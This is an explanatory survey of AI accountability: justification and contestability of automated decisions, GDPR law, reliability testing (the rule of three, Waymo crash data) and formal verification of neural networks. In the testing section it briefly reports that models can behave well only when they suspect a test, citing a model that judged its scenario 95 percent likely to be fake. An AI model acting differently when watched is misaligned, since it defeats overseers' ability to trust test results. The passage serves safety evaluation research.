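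Many tools for explaining AI are meant to give something like a motivating reason. One of them, LIME, builds a simple linear model that matches an opaque model's output in a single case. If a bank refuses Steve a loan, LIME might show that a higher income would have helped. Another applicant would get a different linear model, since a straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere. Babic and colleagues conclude that LIME doesn't reveal what happened inside the opaque model. It also doesn't show that the bank was right to refuse Steve.

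Even perfect transparency wouldn't show that a decision is justified. A simple program for allocating kidneys could be readable by anyone and weigh all the proper factors, but also mark down patients who drive red sports cars. Understanding it would make people trust it less. Conversely, doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works.

Babic and colleagues compare justification to an appeal in an American court. The appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and doesn't try to find out what actually motivated her. Similarly, the hospital could defend Tom's rank by pointing to his need, his chances of surviving surgery and the years he would probably gain. Babic and colleagues want people, not software, to do this moral reasoning.

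Babic and colleagues acknowledge some of the comparison's limits. They note that an appeal court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. They also suggest that Tom's race should never enter into the decision, which is a requirement about how the hospital reached it. A list of good reasons written afterward can't show that the hospital met this requirement.

Reasons that are each acceptable can also be unfair together. Suppose a bank tells a Black applicant with a credit score of 670 that it requires 700, but lends to a white applicant with the same score because it is above 650. Either cutoff would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. The rejected applicant sees only his own letter, so someone else has to compare the letters. That comparison doesn't require looking inside the model, which supports Babic and colleagues, but it does require more than a good reason in each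 case. Tom seems mainly to need justifiability, though transparency is useful for checking that the reasons aren't a pretext.

### When the decision-maker needs an explanation

Some philosophers think people can use a sufficiently accurate program without an explanation, because accuracy leads to better outcomes. Buijsman (2026) replies in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that outcomes also depend on the person who reads the output. An accurate program improves decisions only if people follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

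People are bad at judging when to rely on an AI system. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answer of an AI system that was right 86 percent of the time. They could have matched its accuracy by always accepting its answer. But they were right only 53.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for people without the system. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72 percent of cases.

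People can also trust a program too much. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85 percent accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose AI was 75 percent accurate.

These experiments show that a program's accuracy may not carry over to the final decision. They don't show that explanations would solve the problem, and Buijsman accepts that the explanations now available usually fall short. A defender of accuracy could instead conclude that the human should be removed from the decision, as with IDx-DR. Buijsman's argument therefore applies mainly where the law or good practice keeps a person in charge.

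For those cases, Buijsman recommends using AI to support people so that they can explain the final decision without referring to the program, rather than leaving them merely to check its outputs. A recruiter might use AI to find relevant passages in an application and judge them herself. She could then give a rejected candidate reasons that she understands, which Babic and colleagues also want.

### Which cases are alike?

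The reasons an institution gives one person have to be consistent with how it treats others. Philosophers widely agree that a fair procedure must treat like cases alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022) argue in *Proceed with Caution* that algorithms alone can't do this under structural injustice, when a society's institutions and practices systematically disadvantage some groups, because the algorithms can't identify which cases are relevantly alike.

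Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach imagine a mortgage company whose software accurately predicts who will repay. Applicant A is a single mother with gaps in her career because she couldn't find affordable childcare. B and C are a couple in a district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway, where lenders once refused loans to Black residents, a practice called redlining. D has suffered no comparable injustice. All four are equally likely to default, so the software recommends refusing them all. It treats them alike by the company's standard, but Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think A, B and C differ from D in a way that matters morally.

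They describe structural injustice as a confounder, a hidden cause of both the features the software uses and the risk it predicts. The predictions can therefore stay accurate as long as the injustice lasts. Removing race from the data wouldn't help much, because other features carry the same information. Formerly redlined neighborhoods have more pavement and fewer trees, so even an area's average temperature can stand in for race. Without data on race, it is also harder to see how much race affects the results.

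Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach are right that a prediction of repayment can't settle which differences between people matter. But neither can a clerk who follows a rulebook, and they say their argument probably extends to other procedures. A designer could give the software information about redlining, as they recommend. The problem in their example comes mostly from the company's decision to care only about repayment. A current language model could read a letter from A and recognize that childcare explains the gaps, but someone would still have to decide whether that should count in her favor.

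It is harder to say what the company should do once it knows all this. A's risk of default is real, and defaulting could cost her the house. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach don't commit to a full theory of justice, but they advise decision-makers to gather more information, and sometimes to suspend judgment or delay acting. But for someone who needs a mortgage now, a delay has much the same effect as a refusal. They also say that changing laws and institutions may often be better than changing the algorithm, and this seems the more promising way to help A.

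They call it "doxastic negligence" to form a belief about how to treat someone purely from an algorithm's output, without further deliberation. Taken literally, the term would apply to a doctor who refers every patient IDx-DR flags, unless thinking the policy through beforehand counts as enough deliberation. The charge is more convincing against a lender who turns A away without asking why her record looks as it does.

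### A fact the program never saw

An applicant who thinks a refusal is mistaken needs evidence that could overturn it. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which means accepting the decision and changing one's circumstances, for example by paying off a debt. They argue that tools like LIME are little help in contesting. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This odd result suggests that the model gets some people like her wrong, but its decision about her may still be correct.

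Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can help an applicant challenge a bank's decision. She may show that the bank has wrong information about her. She may learn that equally good models disagree about her case. If 30 out of 100 such models would approve her and 70 would refuse her, at least 30 of them are wrong, whichever answer is correct. Or she may have overruling evidence, a further fact that would change the decision even though the bank made no mistake with the facts it had.

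Suppose a bank gains 1 unit when a customer repays a loan and loses 9 units when she doesn't. By the expected-value formula, it should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 90 percent. Lena, an applicant, has a record that shows a year without work and several late payments. Of 1,000 past customers with the same record, 800 repaid, so the bank estimates her chance of repaying at 80 percent and refuses the loan.

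Lena then proves that she spent the year caring for her dying father and has since returned to a permanent job. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 customers had a similar temporary problem that had ended, and 190 of those 200 repaid.

| Past customers | Number | Repaid | Chance of repayment | Bank's gain from lending to all | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with Lena's record | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 800 − 9 × 200 = −1,000 | Refuse |
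| Those whose temporary problem had ended | 200 | 190 | 95% | 190 − 9 × 10 = 100 | Lend |
| The rest | 800 | 610 | 76% | 610 − 9 × 190 = −1,100 | Refuse |

The refusal was correct given the features the bank used, but it is wrong once the bank knows about Lena's father. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision epistemically correct, relative to a set of features, if it follows from the decision-maker's own threshold and the true probability given those features. They call it normatively correct if it fits the fact the decision-maker ultimately cares about, here whether Lena will repay. Nobody can observe in advance whether she will, and she may yet default, so overruling evidence such as the information about her father is often the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision is normatively incorrect.

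The bank should listen because beliefs should rest on all the evidence available, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the principle of total evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues add a theorem that an ideal decision-maker who uses more features will on average make no more wrong decisions than one who uses fewer. This is true if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but it can fail for a bank with a 90 percent threshold.

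Suppose the bank gains 1 unit from each loan that is repaid and loses 9 from each default. If it lends to 100 people, of whom 95 will repay, it makes 5 mistakes and a profit of 50 units. But suppose that before lending it learns a fact that divides them into a group of 80, of whom 78 will repay, and a group of 20, of whom 17 will. The bank now lends only to the 80. Its profit rises to 60 units, but it makes 19 mistakes, because 2 of the 80 default and 17 of the people it refuses would have repaid. More evidence can't lower the bank's expected profit if the evidence costs nothing to collect, but it can hurt applicants who would have repaid.

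Lena's case is also easier than most, because the example supplies records of 200 people like her. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that a bank usually has no estimate of how an unexpected fact changes the odds, so the applicant has to negotiate, trying to persuade someone that the fact changes the odds enough. They think decision-makers have the most reason to listen when the model predicts poorly or is very uncertain about the person.

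### Access to evidence in 168 legal cases

To contest a decision, people may need evidence that only the institution has. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examines 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, mostly in the United States. The cases cover employment, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits, credit and insurance, and online platforms.

Stewart coded all the cases alone. "Full" access to evidence meant the challengers obtained the system's inputs and outputs, along with either its logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. "Partial" access meant they had the outputs or could infer patterns from overall data. Stewart counted a challenger as winning if they got a settlement of at least $50,000, a favorable judgment, a court order or a regulator's finding. Stewart recoded 50 cases two weeks later and reached the same answer on access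 in 47 of them and on the outcome in 48.

| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Ongoing | Share of finished cases won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers lost six cases despite having full access to evidence. Stewart attributes these losses to Section 230, an American law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The losses without access include *Loomis*. The quality of the institution's explanation seemed to make no difference. Among finished cases with access, challengers won 94 percent of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost.

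Stewart says the figures can't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases may find it easier to persuade a judge to order disclosure. Defendants may also settle once damaging evidence comes out. The way Stewart chose and coded the cases adds to the problem. The cases taken from regulators' enforcement records were consent decrees, large settlements and formal findings, nearly all of which count as wins by definition. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim and no access if their claims were general. A case could therefore count as having access partly because it was strong.

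The number of cases without access is also small and uncertain. One of Stewart's tables has 11 finished cases without access and another has 13. The text describes three losing cases as having had access, but the list of cases records them as having none. The notes on three other losses, all by Uber or Lyft drivers, mention arbitration agreements, which keep disputes out of court, so more evidence might not have helped those drivers. A few coding errors can't explain the gap between 9 percent and more than 90 percent, but the gap is weak evidence of how many more people would win if they all had access.

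Stewart's main argument doesn't depend on that number. It is that a challenge shouldn't fail because the person couldn't see the evidence, which is unfair whatever the challenge's chances otherwise. Stewart proposes a right to test the system with up to 50 altered versions of one's own application, without seeing the system's code. In an invented example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. This wouldn't prove illegal discrimination, but the employer would have to explain the difference. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test a model with other inputs, mainly to find out whether an error in their data mattered.

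### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

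The word "solely" could be a large loophole, since a lender might buy a score from another company and have an employee sign the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A decision still falls outside Article 22 if an employee really weighs the case herself. It may be hard to tell whether she has, since the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study put in less effort when their system was better.

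In February 2025 the Court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to get that result. Giving them a complicated formula isn't enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The right to an explanation comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, on access to personal data, but the Court linked it to the right to contest a decision under Article 22.

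The Court therefore requires information about how the system actually worked, which Babic and colleagues consider less important than good reasons for the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can be read to give people more, including a chance to test the model and to learn whether equally good models give different results. Stewart is less hopeful and says that in practice Article 22 has produced only explanations. On either view, if a bank refuses Lena automatically, she can insist that a person hear about her father and her new circumstances. Article 22 doesn't specify how strong her evidence must be before the bank has to change its decision.

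## How much can testing show before release?

Lena can contest the bank's decision only after its software has refused her. Before that, somebody had to decide that the software was good enough to use, and the main evidence for such a decision is usually a set of tests. Testers who see failures can estimate how common they are, but it is harder to know what to conclude when they see none, which is the best possible result.

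### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

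p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. This means that if the rate were 1 percent or higher, at least 95 percent of 300-trial tests would turn up a failure. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 1 percent, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

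To show that a system fails less than once in a million trials, a tester needs three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number needed to about 4.7 million. This is feasible when a computer can run the trials and check the answers, but not in a study like the IDx-DR trial, where experts had to grade every patient. Even one failure in a million may be too many, because a chatbot that answered 100 million questions a day would fail 100 times a day at that rate.

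For a system that runs continuously, reliability is measured over hours instead of trials. A common target for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call this target reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, showing that one system meets the target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

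### More copies and more debugging

Testing many copies at once saves time, but it can still take too long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated this for an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met the target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running together, the average wait would still be 114 years.

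Engineers can also fix each fault they find and use the trend to predict how reliable the program has become. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08 percent with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the airliner target once 23 bugs were removed, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

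Testing improves reliability more slowly as it goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report that in tests of a military-style command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious engineer would want another long failure-free run after the last fix.

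### An even bet

The rule of three makes no use of what the tester believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with the tester's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them on the result. Let λ be the number of failures per hour. A tester who knows almost nothing might begin by treating every value of λ as equally likely. The chance of t₀ hours without failure is e^(−λt₀), so after a clean run the probability density for λ is

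t₀ × e^(−λt₀),

where the t₀ in front makes the total probability 1. The chance of a further t clean hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all values of λ gives

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. The table shows how quickly the chance falls for longer periods.

| Further hours required | Chance of no failure after a clean 1,000-hour test |
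|---|---|
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The two methods agree closely. A tester who starts from this kind of ignorance ends up 95 percent sure that λ is below 3/t₀.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that hardly anyone is so ignorant, so they also ask what a tester would have to believe beforehand to get a better answer. Suppose she wants even odds that the system will run for a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. In one of their examples, she must already give it a 46 percent chance before the test. The test then raises her estimate to 50 percent, so nearly all of her confidence came from what she believed beforehand.

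### What knowledge of the design can add

In other kinds of engineering, testing can give good grounds for confidence. A beam that holds 20 tons will also hold 10, so engineers can build in a safety margin and test it. Software has no such margin because its failures come from particular combinations of inputs, not from too much of a measurable stress. A program can handle one input correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same.

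A company might point to its record with earlier products. If its methods have produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n previous projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that they will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, that is only 90 percent, even if the new project closely resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs, small changes to proven ones, and keeping the critical functions separate from everything else. They think these measures help, but not enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

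Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject and gave more weight to another kind of claim, that a program has no relevant faults at all. If engineers have good grounds for giving a program a 90 percent chance of being free of dangerous faults, it has at least a 90 percent chance of never failing dangerously, however long people use it. No feasible test could show this. Testing helps if the possible faults would appear quickly. If a faulty version would fail every 1,000 hours on average, 1,000 hours of testing without a failure cut the chance of a fault from 10 percent to about 4 percent. If it would fail only once in a million hours, the same test leaves the chance at almost exactly 10 percent. Formal proof can supply good grounds for believing that a program has no dangerous faults, provided that the mathematical description matches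 the real system.

By 2011 fast computers had also made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini observe that doubts about the test itself then matter more. Suppose an engineer thinks a program is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and there is a 1 percent chance that the checking software can't detect the fault. After a clean run of any length, the chance of a fault is still at least 0.005/0.505, or about 1 percent.

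### From 275 million miles to Waymo's record

The best-known use of these calculations for AI concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report was published, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

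Real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, which makes the testing much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars 20 percent safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of showing it. They concluded that nobody could establish the death rate by test driving before release. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

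The distance needed depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. If they cut injuries by 80 percent instead of 20 percent, an exact version of the calculation gives about 8 million miles instead of 161 million. For deaths, it gives about 580 million miles instead of 11 billion.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are approximate, calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

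| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance alone can't explain the last row, even with only three crashes. A fleet with three such crashes might have a long-run average as high as nine or so over that distance, which would still be about 85 percent below the human figure.

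Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location matters because human drivers have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in the Phoenix one.

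People don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes or airbag deployments.

### What critics dispute

The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo can't compare its cars with sober drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. But it cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 90 percent fewer injury claims than for people driving recent car models. The comparison also can't account for the time of day, though crashes are more common late at night.

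Waymo's analysis of its own cars invites suspicion, but outsiders can check much of it. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* notes that anyone can download the crash data, and that reviewers at the newsletter Understanding AI have occasionally found errors in the reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did its own comparison with human drivers using about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile and a 68 percent lower crash rate overall, though the overall rate was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Other companies are harder to check because, according to IIHS, they publish little or nothing about their mileage and no national rule requires them to.

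The strongest criticism is about deaths. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, the engineer Philip Koopman says that nobody has enough data yet to know anything about fatalities, and that Waymo needs a billion miles. Waymo agrees that it has driven too little to report deaths separately. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only to a record without any deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Human drivers at the national rate would cause about 11 deaths over a billion miles, so five or fewer would be good evidence that a fleet is safer.

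The cars drove these miles after the original release, so the miles could not have justified it. Waymo treats the record as a later check and bases each release on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Simulation can supply part of that evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the software avoids human mistakes, but crashes caused by human drivers contain no examples of mistakes that only the software would make.

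### When the calculation fails

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble later use, which raises the problem of external validity again. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, and none of its five cities gets much snow.

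The system can change, and so can its surroundings. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because each release alone would have too few. It drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. If it had released new software every month, each version would have covered about 17 million. Over that distance, human drivers would have some 64 injury crashes but only three or four serious ones, so even a version with no serious crashes would barely show that it was better than human drivers at avoiding serious harm.

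Trials also have to be independent. Suppose a company tests a chatbot in 3,000 conversations and sees no failures, but the conversations are 100 variations on each of 30 situations. If failure depends only on the situation, the company has effectively run 30 trials, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10 percent, not 0.1 percent.

The same assumption causes trouble when engineers combine several systems by majority vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that each fail on one input in a million and run once a second. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If all three always fail on the same inputs, the chance is 0.36 percent, more than 300,000 times as high. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more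 often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. A company that uses one AI model to check another should expect the same problem, especially if both were trained on similar data.

Rare cases may be missing from the tests. Suppose one real case in 10,000 is of a kind the testers never included. After three million trials without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in a million for the kinds of cases they did include. But the system might fail on every case of the missing kind, and its overall failure rate could then be about 100 in a million.

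Even a complete and representative test is misleading when someone is trying to make the system fail. A failure that random testing would hit once in a billion tries can happen every time if an attacker finds the right input and keeps using it. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only when there is no such attacker. Testers can hire people to attack the system, but a failed attack shows only that those people didn't succeed with the time and methods they had.

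Finally, a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could produce the same clean record as one that always behaves well. More tests of the same kind would not tell them apart, just as more employment records could not reveal diligence. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove that extra computing power can't overcome this limit either. Models do suspect tests. In Anthropic's 2026 replay, Claude Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at only 5 percent.

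### Claims that tests support well

A single failure in testing proves that a system can fail. Knight and Leveson needed only a million inputs to refute the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli note that no feasible experiment could have confirmed that assumption for extremely reliable systems.

Tests are also good at measuring fairly common outcomes in conditions like those of later use. Waymo's injury figures, for example, have been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a comparison after 7.1 million miles found 80 percent fewer injury crashes, close to the latest figure of 82 percent. That was far too few miles to draw any conclusions about deaths.

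How much reliability a system needs depends partly on what it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk to patients. A test of reasonable size could show such an improvement.

Testing can show even very low failure rates for a system that people use rarely and can test quickly. Butler and Finelli imagine testing ten inputs a second for a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours. The test takes over a million years if the program receives ten inputs a second in use, 1.3 years if it receives one a day, and 16 days if it receives one a month. Many AI systems that give verdicts on people could run through stored cases at this speed. But someone has to know the right answer to each case, and for a medical program that may mean paying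 experts to examine millions of patients.

Designers can also build systems whose safety doesn't depend on untestable claims. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry in the early 1990s, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was called on. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

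## What can be proved about an AI system?

Testing shows what a system does with the inputs somebody tries. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a requirement for every input in a stated range. The proof about cars on a bridge worked this way. Neural networks are harder to verify because their behavior comes from training rather than written rules. But a trained network is still a fixed series of calculations, so mathematicians can prove things about it.

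### A proof about a tiny network

Suppose a network controls the brakes of a plane taxiing along a runway. The input x is how far the plane has drifted from the center line, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge. The output y is how hard to brake, and the wheels lock if y is more than 1. Between them are two nodes, a and b:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

Each node is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The property to prove is that y ≤ 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1.

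The quickest method is to work out the range of each node in turn. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to settle the question, because the method doesn't take into account that a and b are never both positive. Considering two cases gives a tighter limit. If x ≥ 0, then a = x and b = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x < 0, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every allowed input, which testing individual values could not do, so they prove that the wheels never lock.

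*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that modern tools compute ranges first and split the problem into cases only if the ranges are too wide. A tool that never splits may return "unknown", but it won't count a false property as proved. Splitting eventually gives a definite answer, but each ReLU can double the number of cases.

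### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known real example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It outputs either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early version looked up the answer in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer. To replace the table, researchers trained 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

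Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in an encounter that had not been simulated. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that this could not happen for particular kinds of encounter. They could not check every combination of cases, because 300 ReLUs with two cases each have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

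Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that would violate the property. During the search it lets some ReLUs temporarily have the wrong output, then corrects them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after several corrections have failed. Often, only about 10 percent of the ReLUs had to be split. If the search shows that no such input exists, the property is proved. The table gives some of the results.

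| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 | True for all 42 | 11 hours |
| "Strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | True | 5 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" never rated the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 36 | True for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
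| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical gap is large and the last advice was "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| Never a strong turn when the vertical gap is large | 1 | No answer in the time allowed | |

The two kinds of failure had different causes. In the "weak left" case, the network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace, and the researchers planned to retrain it. In the other case, the requirement was wrong, and the 35 networks that sometimes rated "clear of conflict" worst were acceptable. They strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, so they could recommend a turn even when the other aircraft was far away.

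The successful proofs concern only the networks' advice. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision, and left that to later work. They also acknowledge that Reluplex's rounded arithmetic could produce a wrong answer despite their precautions against rounding errors.

### Larger networks

Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days to solve, and the competition now allows 116 seconds for each. The table shows the range of networks in the 2026 competition. The tools don't solve every problem in it.

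| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | From every safe state in a bounded range, the system stays safe |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is right throughout a set of encounters |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A picture keeps its label if each color value changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | A picture keeps its label if certain pixels change slightly |

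The properties that can be proved become much narrower as networks get larger. A proof about a small control network can cover every situation in which it might operate. A proof about VGG16 covers only one photograph and its near copies. It shows that the label stays the same across them, but not that the label is right. The transformers in these proofs, which belong to the same family of networks as language models, are deliberately tiny. They have two or three layers and label only about 60 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

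Verification tools can also be wrong. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the winning tool proved 1,493 properties and refuted 1,082 in the main part of the contest. Three of the seven tools gave some incorrect answers or failed to supply a counterexample. One of these did so 55 times, but it relies on sampling, so its positive answers were not proofs. The organizers also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. They hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

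Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that a single layer with 262,144 nodes and 4,096 inputs takes up about 4 gigabytes before verification begins. They saved memory by spreading the work over two processors, but the method that saved the most memory gave much looser ranges on deeper networks.

Formal verification does not yet work for large language models. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small one has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) calls the opacity of these models a fundamental challenge for certification and draws on the theory of simpler machines to address it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks a weaker guarantee, a limit on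 the probability of unsafe behavior.

Engineers can sometimes verify a small part of a language system instead. One set of problems in the competition concerns a filter that detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 inner nodes classifies the list. Researchers reword a question in many ways, draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and try to prove that the filter classifies every point in the box correctly. A user may still word the question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

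### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to get guarantees about what an AI system does to the world, as well as about its outputs. It has three parts:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It has to include every future effect that matters for safety, and where it is uncertain it should err on the side of caution.
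- The **specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable. It should reflect the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.
- The **verifier** produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Other people must be able to check it.

The guarantee can be weaker than a proof that nothing can go wrong. It may be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or even an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing power.

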